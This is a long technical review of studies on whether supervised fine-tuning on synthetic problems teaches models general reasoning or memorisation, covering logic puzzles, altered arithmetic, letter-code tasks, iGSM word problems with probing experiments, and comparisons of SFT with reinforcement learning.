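If Oliver were a knave, Jacob's statement would be false if Jacob were a knight and true if he were a knave, and neither is possible. So Oliver is a knight in both puzzles, and his statement settles what Jacob is. A model that has memorised the original will call Jacob a knave both times. The team's memorisation score measures how often this sort of thing happens:

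$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR})$$

Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves, and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those that it still solves after a small change to the puzzle. A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 40 of those 90 after a change, scores 0.5. *Logic-RL* (2025) uses the same score to compare SFT with RL.

Xie's team fine-tuned the base model Llama3-8B for 50 passes and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for five, usually on 1,000 puzzles of one size. Some training sets gave only the answers, while others included the program's steps. Memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles, meaning that the models solved about half of the puzzles in their original form but not after a change. Changing the logic hurt performance more than changing the names or the order of the statements.

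During the same training, the models also improved on puzzles they had never seen. Their memorisation score rose, but of the training puzzles they could solve, the share they failed after a small change fell. Both can happen because the score also depends on accuracy. Suppose a model first solves 20% of the training puzzles, and still solves a quarter of those after a change. Its score is 0.15. If it later solves all the puzzles, and half of them after a change, its score is 0.50, even though it has become more consistent. A rising score therefore doesn't mean that memory is replacing reasoning. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found both in models trained on four-digit additions and two-step questions about relationships, some with wrong answers. The models memorised the wrong answers but still computed the intermediate results of the correct method.

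Training on puzzles of one size generally raised accuracy on the other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no written steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Random guessing would solve one in 256. Llama3-8B, trained on the same kind of data, solved 87% of three-person puzzles, although its training set contained none of that size.

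With 10,000 puzzles, adding the steps usually helped further. The exception was two-person puzzles, where GPT-4o-mini sometimes repeated assumptions in a loop and never reached a conclusion. Llama3-8B learned poorly from the steps when it was trained on only 1,000 puzzles.

Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong. The team had made each wrong answer by choosing how many people's roles to reverse, from one to all of them. They suggest that the model learned from the roles that were still correct. But if every number was equally likely, an average of three roles in a five-person puzzle were wrong, so the model saw more wrong roles than correct ones. At least part of the gain more likely came from learning the answer format. GPT-4o-mini, which was already good at following instructions, did not improve when all the answers were wrong, but it did when half of them were.

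Memory alone can't explain success on new puzzles of a different size. But as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have learned shortcut rules that solve only some of the puzzles, which would explain why they never reached 100%.

### False arithmetic

In *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on arithmetic that contradicts their earlier training. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Phi-3 families and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The training sets contained about 3,000 expressions. In one version, each digit from 2 to 9 stands for the number one below it, and 1 stands for nine. The expression 33 × 4 then means 22 × 3, and the model should write the answer, 66, as 77.

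The team tested the models on word problems, which did not appear in the training set. In one, a chef divides 35 potatoes equally among 23 dishes. Under the false rule this is 24 ÷ 12 = 2, so the model should answer 3. The models scored over 90% on new expressions and generally over 80% on word problems. They had to answer without writing any intermediate steps, so they could not write out an expression like the training examples and complete it.

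The models may only have learned to translate the digits, solve the problem in the usual way and translate the result back. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the digits and changed the operations. In one version, *a* + *b* equals the ordinary sum plus 3, so a farmer who has 4 cows and buys 6 more ends up with 13. A model has to recognise that buying cows calls for addition before it can apply the false rule. The models again carried the rule over to word problems.

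Two models that also accept images carried false operations over from text to pictures of arithmetic problems. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 91.5% on the pictures under the false rules and 96.0% under the ordinary rules, while LLaVA-NeXT-8B scored 57.8% and 72.6%, respectively. Chen and colleagues also found that models could apply contradictory rules in language reasoning tasks, which they added in the published version of the study.

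These models had already learned to turn a story into an operation, so SFT only had to change what the operation produced. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can replace one part of an existing procedure and that the rest of the procedure will use the new part, but it does not show that SFT can teach a whole procedure.

Good scores on the training task did not guarantee transfer to word problems. A Phi-3 model with the last 27 of its 32 layers frozen still learned the expressions, but its accuracy was about 80 points lower on word problems than on expressions.

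### Rules that the model must infer

Chen's experiment used the same rule in training and testing. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SFT can teach the more general skill of working out an unfamiliar rule. Each prompt shows several calculations that follow an altered rule, then gives a new expression to solve. One of the nine types of rule makes every result negative, so 123 + 10 is −133. Another adds a constant to every result, and others swap, reverse or rotate the digits.

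The team fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts for each rule, with eight examples in each prompt. They compared it with Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model. After training on all nine rules, the fine-tuned model beat the comparison model by up to 60.6 points on its training prompts. Most gains on new prompts were much smaller, and it scored 21.4 points lower on swapped digits. Negation was the clear exception, with a gain of 55.1 points.

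The team also trained a model on eight rules and tested it on the ninth. The model scored 31.3 points higher than the comparison model on negation and 0.4 points higher on modular arithmetic (where the answer is a remainder), but 25.5 points lower on swapped digits. A model trained on a single rule did worse on all the others.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the model memorised superficial patterns, but some of the losses have other possible explanations. The comparison model had been through Alibaba's much broader instruction tuning, so a lower score doesn't show that this SFT damaged the base model. A model that tries to apply the rule and makes mistakes can also score lower than one that ignores it, because rotating the digits leaves the ordinary answer correct in 65% of questions. This could account for some of the 14.3 points the fine-tuned model lost on new rotation prompts.

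When the researchers trained a separate model on each rule and tested it on that rule, most models improved substantially, with gains of more than 50 points on negation and on a rule that substitutes a trigonometric value for the first number. SFT could often improve performance on a particular type of rule, but it did not produce a general ability to infer new ones.

### Letter codes

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, so that no earlier knowledge could help or interfere. Each problem is a string of letters followed by commands. F1 shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPL into NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, turning APPL into PPLA. For APPL F1 F2, the written intermediate step is NCCY and the answer is CCYN.

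The models got the entire solution right every time on the command sequences they had trained on. When they trained on three of the four possible pairs of commands and were tested on the fourth, they got 0.01% right. If the missing pair was F1 F1, for example, they wrote the first step correctly and then gave a wrong answer, apparently because they followed the familiar pattern F1 F2.

Models trained only on F1 F2 answered every F2 F1 problem correctly but never wrote the correct steps. They could do this because the order of these two commands doesn't affect the answer. When the team replaced F1 with a command that reverses the string, order did matter, and accuracy on the swapped sequence was zero.

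The models also failed when the length of the string changed. After training on four-letter strings, they solved all the four-letter problems but none with two, three, five or six letters. One model gave a four-letter answer to a problem about the five-letter string IGLLQ.

The team took larger models already trained on ordinary language, fine-tuned them on the letter problems, and repeated some of the tests. The table gives the share of problems whose whole solution was right.

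| Change from the training problems | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of known commands | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One or both commands never seen in training | 0% | 0% |
| One command instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three commands instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% noise in the problem | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| 30% noise in the problem | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Some of these failures are weak evidence about reasoning. Neither a model nor a person could learn what F1 means from training data that never includes it. The noise inserts, deletes or replaces symbols. Deleting a letter or command changes the problem, and replacing one can leave no definite answer. The failures on new combinations are stronger evidence, because the training data did show what each command does.

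A little extra training fixed the problem. Models that had learned F1 F1 quickly learned F2 F2 when Zhao and colleagues added a 0.015% share of examples, which is about 70 if the share is of all 456,976 four-letter strings. They describe this sort of fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. But memorising 70 examples would not let a model solve hundreds of thousands of others, so the models must have learned something general about the new sequence, even if they could not recombine its parts.

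### Why the results differ

Model size can't explain the split, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model transferred what it learned from knights and knaves puzzles but failed on letter codes. Qwen2.5 models did well on false arithmetic, but a Qwen2.5 model of similar size did badly on MatheMagic.

Model size sometimes matters within an experiment. Zhao's team tested the widest range of sizes and found that larger models learned new sequences from fewer examples but failed just as badly outside their training data. Chen's team compared two Llama models on harder false rules. When *a* + *b* meant *a*² + *b*, accuracy on word problems was 20 points lower than on expressions for the 8B model and 62 points lower for the 3B model. Those two models come from different releases, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, so they may differ in more than size.

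**Number and variety of examples.** Xie's team trained the same model on 1,000 and on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, and the larger set gave much better results on every puzzle size. Both runs made five passes through the data, so the larger set also meant ten times as much training. Across experiments, the number of examples explains little of the difference in results. O'Brien's nine-rule training set had 22,500 prompts, several times more than the 3,000 or so expressions that were enough for Chen's models.

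Variety is a better candidate, although none of the four experiments isolates it. Xie's generator can produce about 10<sup>24</sup> different eight-person puzzles, so a model would not solve many of them by memorising a few patterns. For the test of new combinations, Zhao's models trained on many strings but at most three pairs of commands, and could reach a perfect training score by learning each pair as a fixed routine. Zhao's team also fine-tuned the larger models for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, about 3 million in all. Hosseini's team had found that prolonged training on a narrow set of questions made Gemma2-27B worse at combining them, and the same may have happened to Zhao's larger models.

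*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports a related pattern in a card game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Early in SFT, models usually followed changed instructions, but they soon stopped. If the instructions never vary in training, a model can ignore them without doing worse on the training examples. Yu and colleagues suggest that poor generalisation after SFT may reflect training conditions like these rather than a basic limit of the method. They cite an experiment in which SFT on written steps with varied prompts generalised better than RL.

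*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument. In a simplified model of training with *K* solution methods, SFT generalises to new mixtures of methods if each method in the mixture has a probability of at least 1/log *K* in the training data. With natural logarithms and 100 methods, that threshold is 22%, so at most four methods could meet it. This suggests that even a large dataset can give most of its methods too small a share of the examples, although the theorem doesn't show that rarer methods must fail.

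**Stating the rule.** O'Brien's team gave models the same problems with and without a statement of the rule. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-72B with no extra fine-tuning and 512 examples in each prompt.

| Altered rule | 123 + 10 under the rule | Rule stated | Rule not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the first number with a trigonometric value | 10.5 | 99.6% | 30.7% |
| Reverse the digits | 223 | 85.3% | 24.9% |
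| Write the result in another base | 205 (in base 8) | 43.6% | 36.0% |

For the first two rules, the model's main difficulty was finding the rule, but it struggled to convert numbers to another base even when the prompt stated the base. GPT-5 was much better at inferring rules. It averaged 87.7% with 512 examples and no statement of the rule, compared with 83.7% with the statement alone.

The models' existing knowledge also interfered. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 16.5% after eight examples in which familiar operators had swapped meanings, such as + for multiplication. It scored 57.8% when letters, which had no old meaning to override, replaced the operators. Xie's models likewise solved almost none of the puzzles that redefined knights as liars. Yet Chen's models learned to override ordinary arithmetic from training examples, without any statement of the false rule.

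This difference could explain why false arithmetic transferred and MatheMagic did not. Chen's models had thousands of training examples of one fixed rule, while O'Brien's had to identify a rule from eight examples each time. But O'Brien's team compared stated and unstated rules only in prompts. None of the four teams fine-tuned one model on a statement of a rule and another on examples of it. Peng's theorem-based training comes closer, but its two training sets also differed in authorship and style.

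**Distance from the training data.** Zhao and colleagues argue that performance depends on how different the test problems are from the training problems, and they support this with a bound:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *R*<sub>test</sub> is the expected loss on test problems, *R̂*<sub>train</sub> is the average loss on *n* training examples, and *B* is the largest possible loss. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The distance *Δ* is 0 if the training and test problems come from the same distribution and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap.

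The bound caps the loss but does not predict that it will be high. When *Δ* is 1, the right-hand side is at least 2*B*, more than the largest possible loss, so the bound is consistent with any loss. *Δ* is 1 when a model trains on eight-person puzzles and is tested on three-person ones, or trains on expressions and is tested on word problems. In both cases the models transferred much of what they had learned.

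The two teams that varied the distance between training and test problems within one experiment got opposite results. Xie's models improved on most other puzzle sizes, while Zhao's failed as soon as the string length changed. The distance seems to matter less than what the training and test problems have in common. A three-person puzzle requires the same checks for contradictions as an eight-person one, and training on thousands of different puzzles favors learning those checks. But a model trained only on four-letter strings can get every training problem right while always writing four letters.

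## Can a model trained only on synthetic problems learn to plan a solution?

Zhao's models learned letter codes from scratch and failed when the strings changed length. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, got a much better result from a small network trained from scratch only on program-generated word problems. It solved problems with more steps than any in its training data. Its solutions also contained almost no unnecessary steps, which the team took as evidence that it plans a solution before writing it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the training and dispute how much the written solutions show.

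### One problem from the generator

Both teams used a program called iGSM, which can produce an unlimited supply of problems like the grade-school ones in GSM8K. It starts from a hierarchy, such as habitats, the animals in each habitat and the organs in each animal. It picks a few items at each level and sets some quantities, such as how many manatees live in each salt marsh. Some are plain numbers, and others depend on up to four other quantities. The program writes one sentence for each quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question.

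Here is an example from Puduppully's team, slightly reworded. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). Each estuary has two walruses. Each salt marsh has three more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does each salt marsh have?

| Step | Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ilea in each manatee | Given | 18 |
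| 2 | Manatees in each salt marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| 3 | Salivary glands in each manatee | Same as step 2 | 21 |
| 4 | Organs in each manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| 5 | Organs in each salt marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 39 becomes its remainder, 16, and 336 becomes 14. This keeps every number between 0 and 22, so a model's failures are unlikely to come from difficult arithmetic.

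The problem doesn't explicitly define the quantities in steps 4 and 5, so a model has to learn from many problems that ilea and salivary glands are both organs, and that the total for a marsh is the number of animals times the number of organs in each animal. The walruses are a distraction that the solution never uses.

The program keeps a dependency graph, which records the other quantities that each quantity depends on. It follows the graph back from the question to find every quantity the answer requires. The training solution calculates only those quantities, each one after the quantities it depends on.

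A problem's difficulty is the number of operations in its solution. Each step in the table counts as one operation, even the steps that only state a given number or copy one, but adding three quantities counts as two. In the setting both teams used, the training problems had up to 15 operations and the test problems up to 23. Ye's team estimated that 15-operation problems have at least seven billion solution patterns, even ignoring the names and numbers. They used separate patterns for training and testing, so the model could not pass the test by recalling a pattern.

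### Longer problems and shortest solutions

The model had the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with about 124 million parameters and a newer way of encoding word positions. Its parameters started at random values, so it had none of GPT-2's knowledge of language. It was trained for 100,000 steps on freshly generated problems, which totaled about 39 billion tokens.

Ye and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if a program could verify every step. By this standard, the model solved 99.1% of new 15-operation problems, 91.8% of 20-operation problems and 76.8% of 23-operation problems. A second model, trained on problems with up to 21 operations, solved 82.8% of 32-operation problems. The team chose test problems with about as much text as the training problems, so they required more steps but not the ability to handle longer passages. Zhao's models had to handle strings of unfamiliar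 length, which may be one reason they did so much worse.

The correct solutions also contained almost no unneeded quantities, with an average that rounded to 0.00 at every length from 15 to 23 operations. A model could instead have calculated every quantity it could until it reached the answer. In the manatee problem, the ilea and the walruses are both given numbers, so a solution could validly start with either. To start with the ilea every time, a model needs some information about what the question requires before it writes anything.

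People often get this information by working backwards on paper from the question. The training solutions contained only the forward calculation, so Ye's team inferred that the network had learned to do the backward reasoning internally.

### What the network's activations contain

To test this inference, the team used six kinds of probe, small classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activations. The experiments appear in a longer version of the paper, *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

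| What the probe predicts | Correct prediction in the manatee problem, after step 1 |
|---|---|
| Does the question require this quantity? | Manatees yes, walruses no |
| Does one quantity depend on another? | Manatees depend on ilea |
| Has the solution calculated this quantity yet? | Ilea yes, manatees no |
| What is its value? | Ilea 18, manatees not yet known |
| Could the next step calculate it? | Manatees and walruses yes, salivary glands no |
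| Is it both required and ready? | Manatees yes, walruses no |

The researchers froze the trained network and added the name of a quantity to the end of the problem. They then trained a probe, consisting of a linear classifier on the last layer's activations and a small adjustment to the input layer. For comparison, they did the same with a network with random parameters. The probes were much more accurate on the trained network, so most of the information had to come from its training on iGSM.

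Before the first step of the solution, a probe was 99.8% accurate at predicting whether the question required a given quantity on 15-operation problems, and 94.7% accurate on 23-operation problems. Another probe could detect which quantities depended on which, even before the question appeared and even for quantities that the answer did not require. Ye and colleagues call this a skill beyond what the training data required. But it may have been useful in training, because the question came at the end of the text and working out the dependencies earlier would leave less to do once it appeared.

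Deeper networks did much better than wide, shallow ones. On 32-operation problems, a four-layer network solved 27.3%, while a 20-layer network about half its size solved 87.4%. Probes could identify required quantities close to the question from the early layers, but could reliably identify those several links away only from later layers. This is consistent with the network tracing the dependencies back from the question a few links at a time through successive layers.

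A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The best evidence of use is that probe errors coincided with solution errors. On 23-operation problems, the probe for whether a quantity was ready to calculate was right 99.0% of the time overall, but only 70.9% of the time on the first wrong quantity in a faulty solution. The team did not alter the information to see whether the solution changed, which would have been a stronger test. They also trained the probes for as many steps as the model, so the probes may have computed some of the answers instead of reading them from the network, although the comparison with a random network limits how much.

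In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) sent the model back to the end of the previous sentence to try again whenever the readiness probe signalled a mistake. This raised accuracy on 23-operation problems only from 78% to 80%. A detector that made no mistakes helped far more, so even a 1% error rate in the probe greatly reduced the benefit over a long solution. The experiment shows that the activations contain some usable warning of an error, but the researchers had to add the mechanism that acted on it.

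### Right answers from wrong steps

Ye counted right answers reached through wrong steps as failures, so the accuracy figures don't show how often the model produced them. Puduppully's team scored the answer and the steps separately. Their program counts a trace as valid if it can read the trace, every symbol is defined before it is used, each step uses exactly the quantities in the dependency graph, the arithmetic is right, and the last step defines the quantity in the question.

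A model might calculate the organs in each manatee by adding the number of ilea to the number of manatees in the marsh instead of the number of salivary glands. The answer is still right because there are 21 manatees and 21 salivary glands, but the trace is invalid. The checker doesn't check how a step combines its quantities, however, so a trace that multiplies the right quantities in the wrong pairs can pass as valid and still give a wrong answer. Of the 4,096 problems at 20 operations, 132 had a valid trace with a wrong answer, almost all for this reason.

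Puduppully and colleagues trained their main model with Ye's recipe, using only valid, minimal solutions. The last column of the table is a share of the right answers.

| Operations | Right answer | Right answer and valid trace | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 53.2% | 21.4% |
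| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, a right answer was therefore much weaker evidence that the steps were right. At 23 operations, just over half of the invalid traces with right answers had no fault that a reader could find without comparing them with the problem. Puduppully's team see this as a warning for anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought.

The rise to 31.6% reflects an increase in invalid traces, which went from 20% of all traces to 58% as the problems got longer. The share of invalid traces that ended in the right answer stayed between 32% and 34% at every length from 20 to 23 operations, so the team's counts don't suggest that the answers came to depend less on the steps. Validity also remained a good predictor of success, since 94% of the valid traces at 23 operations led to the right answer.

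Modular arithmetic probably makes invalid solutions reach the right answer more often than they would in ordinary mathematics. Of the 750 invalid traces with right answers at 23 operations, 234 used a wrong quantity that had the same value as the right one or gave the same result. Another 119 later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Coincidences are frequent with only 23 possible values, and iGSM also produces many zeros because any total that the problem doesn't mention counts as zero. A model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. The checker couldn't read most of the remaining 397 traces, often because they used an undefined symbol.

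The new model was also weaker than the original, producing a right answer with a valid trace on 39.7% of the 23-operation problems, compared with 76.8% for Ye's model. Puduppully's team don't explain the gap, and doubling the training raised their figure only to 41.3%. A second run with the same recipe got 47.3% of the answers right, compared with 58.0% in the first. If a third of the faulty solutions from Ye's model also ended in the right answer, about 9% of its right answers would have had invalid traces, far fewer than the new model's 31.6%.

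The later study nevertheless confirms that the model can solve longer problems than it trained on. At 20 operations, five more than in any training problem, 77% of its solutions had both a correct answer and a valid trace. A model that had learned only to reproduce solutions of familiar lengths could not have done this.

### Does a minimal solution show a plan?

Puduppully's team point out that the model wrote minimal solutions after being trained only on minimal solutions. They trained other models on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not. On 15-operation problems, which contained an average of 2.66 unneeded quantities, a model trained this way calculated an average of 2.45 of them. The model trained on minimal solutions calculated almost none.

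This shows that the model's preference for short solutions depends on its training. Few people would have expected otherwise, since the loss rewards copying the style of the training solutions. Ye's argument was that copying that style on a new problem still requires the model to work out which quantities are needed, because the training solutions don't reveal them.

More surprisingly, when 90% of the training solutions calculated everything and 10% were minimal, 73.9% of the model's solutions to 15-operation problems were minimal. Some of these problems had no unneeded quantities, but when there were some, the model left them all out about 58% of the time. Minimal solutions in a tenth of the training data were apparently enough to teach it to calculate only what was needed. They were more common in its output than in training, possibly because the model always wrote the most probable continuation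 instead of sampling in proportion to the probabilities.

Models also didn't need to select the right quantities to solve long problems. Two models trained to calculate everything correctly answered 68.7% and 67.0% of the 23-operation problems, better than the models trained on minimal solutions, although they did worse on 15-operation problems. They probably benefited from practice at writing longer solutions. Generalising to longer problems is therefore not, by itself, evidence of planning.

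Another objection is that, according to Puduppully's team, every training question asks about a quantity at the end of the dependency graph, one that nothing else depends on. A model could then appear to select what the question requires when it was only working towards the end of the graph.

After choosing the question, the generator adds quantities that aren't needed to answer it, some of which can depend on the answer. In the example Ye's team printed, the question is how many backpacks Central High has, and the number of dance studios at Riverview High depends on that number. A model that always continued to the end of the graph would also calculate the number of dance studios.

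Still, the standard test gives a model little chance to show that it can select what a solution needs. Half of the 20-operation problems contain nothing unneeded, and the share rises to 60% at 23 operations. Puduppully's team therefore generated a wider set of problems, most with between 6 and 11 irrelevant sentences, and also changed existing problems to ask about a different quantity. For example, if the manatee problem asked for the number of salivary glands in each manatee, the solution should stop after step 3. Ye's team had also changed questions in this way.

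The table shows results for problems that originally required 20 operations. The last column counts only solutions with the right answer.

| Problems | Question | Right answers | Solutions with an unneeded quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 84.5% | 0.4% |
| Standard | Re-asked | 86.9% | 3.7% |
| Wider | Original | 67.6% | 1.3% |
| Wider | Re-asked | 76.3% | 9.6% |

Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded steps on re-asked questions lay on the route to the original question, compared with only 18% to 28% of the available unneeded quantities. The model was sometimes still calculating towards the question that the generator would normally have asked. This shortcut works on the training questions but not on re-asked ones.

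In Puduppully and colleagues' results, more than 96% of the correct solutions to standard re-asked problems, and more than 90% of those to wider ones, contained no unneeded steps. Minimality therefore mostly survives a change of question, although they conclude that it fails. If the model had ignored the new question and always worked towards the original one, nearly all of its solutions would have contained extra steps. It evidently used the new question to choose its steps, with a bias towards the old one.

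Ye's team had already found an average of 0.12 unneeded quantities per correct solution on re-asked questions with 20 operations. The probe wrongly classed 61% of these quantities as required. Ye's team call this a planning error, while Puduppully's team attribute the extra steps to how the training questions were chosen. Both can be right, since that choice could have biased the network's internal estimate of what a question requires.

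Puduppully's team did not repeat the probing experiments, and an invalid or padded trace doesn't contradict them. The probes remained 93% to 96% accurate on re-asked questions across the different lengths. Short solutions are no longer direct evidence of planning, because the standard questions hardly tested it. There is better evidence that the network has information about the required quantities before it writes. This is a limited kind of planning, an estimate of which quantities belong in the solution. Neither study shows that the network determines the order of the steps in advance.

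### Training on the wrong steps

If a model uses its written steps to reach the answer, training it on bad steps should make its answers less accurate. Following the design of an earlier study of mazes, Puduppully's team trained some models on "swapped" traces, which are solutions copied from unrelated problems, each followed by the right answer to the actual problem. For other models, they shuffled all the tokens in the opening sentences of each correct solution and left the rest intact. They trained another model on answers alone.

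| Training traces | All problems up to 15 operations | 10 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| None | 87.6% | 58.2% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 36.6% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 95.4% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
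| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 90.7% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

None of the models trained on swapped traces, scrambled traces or no traces wrote a valid trace. In one problem, each shark has 11 of one bone, the same number as each bass has of another. The model trained on swapped traces wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, all with the value zero, and then gave the correct answer, 11.

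The swapped model scored 81.7%, lower than the 87.6% of the model that wrote no steps, so the irrelevant steps did not help and probably hurt. In Li's fine-tuning experiment, too, steps from other problems led to slightly worse results than no steps.

Both scores are high mainly because the generator favours short problems. Almost half of the problems in the first column have four operations or fewer, and models with swapped traces or no traces solved nearly all of these. On 15-operation problems, their accuracy was not far above the 15% that a model could get by always answering 0. Models needed correct steps to do much better than this on long problems, but hardly needed them on the shortest ones.

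A different explanation applies to the scrambled traces. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did no measurable harm, but it also removed little information. The first step of a solution can't depend on an earlier one, so it usually copies a given number. The rest of the solution remained readable, even though the checker rejected the whole trace because of its opening.

Larger scrambled blocks could still contain useful results. In one solution with 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model wrote an unreadable block and then continued in normal sentences, using the correct values, 13 and 22, for two quantities it had never properly defined. The block probably held intermediate results in a form that the model could use but a reader could not. This is good evidence that a trace can help a model without being a valid derivation. The content of the steps still seems to matter, since performance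 collapsed as the scrambled portion grew. Models with at least 75% of the sentences scrambled often failed to stop on problems longer than those in training.

The no-trace model solved 58% of the 10-operation problems without writing anything down. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studied how a similar model, also trained from scratch, calculates without writing out its steps. Its training problems were chains of up to five additions and subtractions modulo 23. When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved all new problems of the lengths it had seen in training, 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven.

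The team then replaced some of the network's activations with activations from a slightly different problem and observed how the output changed. Intermediate results appeared at the end of each step and passed to the next through successive layers. This is more direct evidence of internal step-by-step calculation than a probe can give, because the researchers intervened in the calculation instead of only predicting something from it.

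When Lin and colleagues shuffled the steps in training, the model instead learned to combine the numbers directly. Given *a* = 1 + 4 and *d* = *a* − 3, this gives the correct value, 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, and the order of the terms doesn't matter. But if *d* = 9 − *a*, the correct value is 4, while combining the visible numbers with their signs gives 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The model did badly on problems like this, in which a calculated quantity is subtracted from something else.

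iGSM shuffles its sentences too, so the no-trace model may rely partly on similar shortcuts. Nobody has tested this, and iGSM's products and totals make the simplest version of the rule less useful. Lin's result does show that the same small network can learn either a sound internal procedure or a shortcut, depending only on how the problems are arranged.

### From scratch is not fine-tuning

The iGSM models learned everything, including their limited English, from synthetic problems, so they could not have relied on earlier knowledge. This also makes the experiments a poor guide to how SFT on synthetic data affects a model that has already learned mathematics from the web.

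The models were trained on a continuous supply of new problems with exact solutions in a fixed format, whereas a dataset like OpenMathInstruct-2 is limited in size and includes flawed solutions. A model that learns from billions of tokens of perfect examples to select the right quantities might not learn to do so from a smaller, noisier set. But a pretrained model might need far fewer examples because it already has relevant skills.

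One iGSM experiment compared training from scratch with fine-tuning. In their paper on learning from mistakes, Ye and colleagues inserted errors into the solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. Training a model from scratch on these solutions, with errors at half of the steps, raised accuracy on 23-operation problems from 78% to about 94%. But when they first trained a model on error-free solutions and then fine-tuned it on solutions with corrections using LoRA, which trains only a few added parameters, accuracy did not improve significantly. Fine-tuning all the parameters did improve accuracy, but only with about as much data as the original training had used.

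So a model can learn a skill when trained from scratch but fail to learn it through light fine-tuning on the same kind of data. The result concerns one skill in a very small model, and LoRA is more restrictive than ordinary SFT. Still, success on iGSM doesn't by itself show that instruction tuning would teach the same skills.

Ye's team are cautious about extending their findings to large models, although they note that GPT-4o made the same types of mistake on iGSM problems, calculating quantities that were unnecessary or whose inputs had not yet been calculated. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many different faults in reasoning would produce one of those mistakes. Puduppully's team also say that their failure rates should not be extrapolated to the leading models. Together, the two studies establish that next-token training on synthetic solutions can produce a selective,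 multi-step procedure that works on longer problems than those in training, but becomes unreliable as problem length increases.

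## Does training on mathematics improve reasoning in other subjects?

If SFT on mathematics teaches a general method, such as trying an approach, checking it and backtracking after mistakes, a model should also improve in subjects that its training data doesn't cover. In 2025, one team reported that RL produces this transfer and SFT mostly doesn't, and another found a similar contrast when only the rules or images within a task changed. Later studies found that SFT can also improve reasoning in other subjects, although some of their evidence is weaker than it looks.

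### The claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter Meta model that accepts images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model must combine the values of four playing cards, using each once, to make 24. The researchers told the model during training that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, and during testing that they count as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It learned to steer with compass points such as "northeast", but the test required commands such as "slightly left".

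The team gave the model some SFT, then continued with more SFT on one copy and RL on another, using equal amounts of computing.

| Change between training and test | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new commands | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
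| Navigation in images, new commands | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game, red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

For new commands, navigation accuracy is the percentage of correct steps, not of correct routes. A model whose accuracy falls from 81% to 1% probably kept writing compass points, which the test no longer accepted, rather than forgetting how to navigate.

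RL improved every score, but the model still failed 85% of the text card problems under the new values. The improvement also depended on letting the model retry problems during RL after a checker identified its errors. Accuracy under the new values rose by 6.0 points over training with up to ten checks per problem, but by only 0.5 points with a single check.

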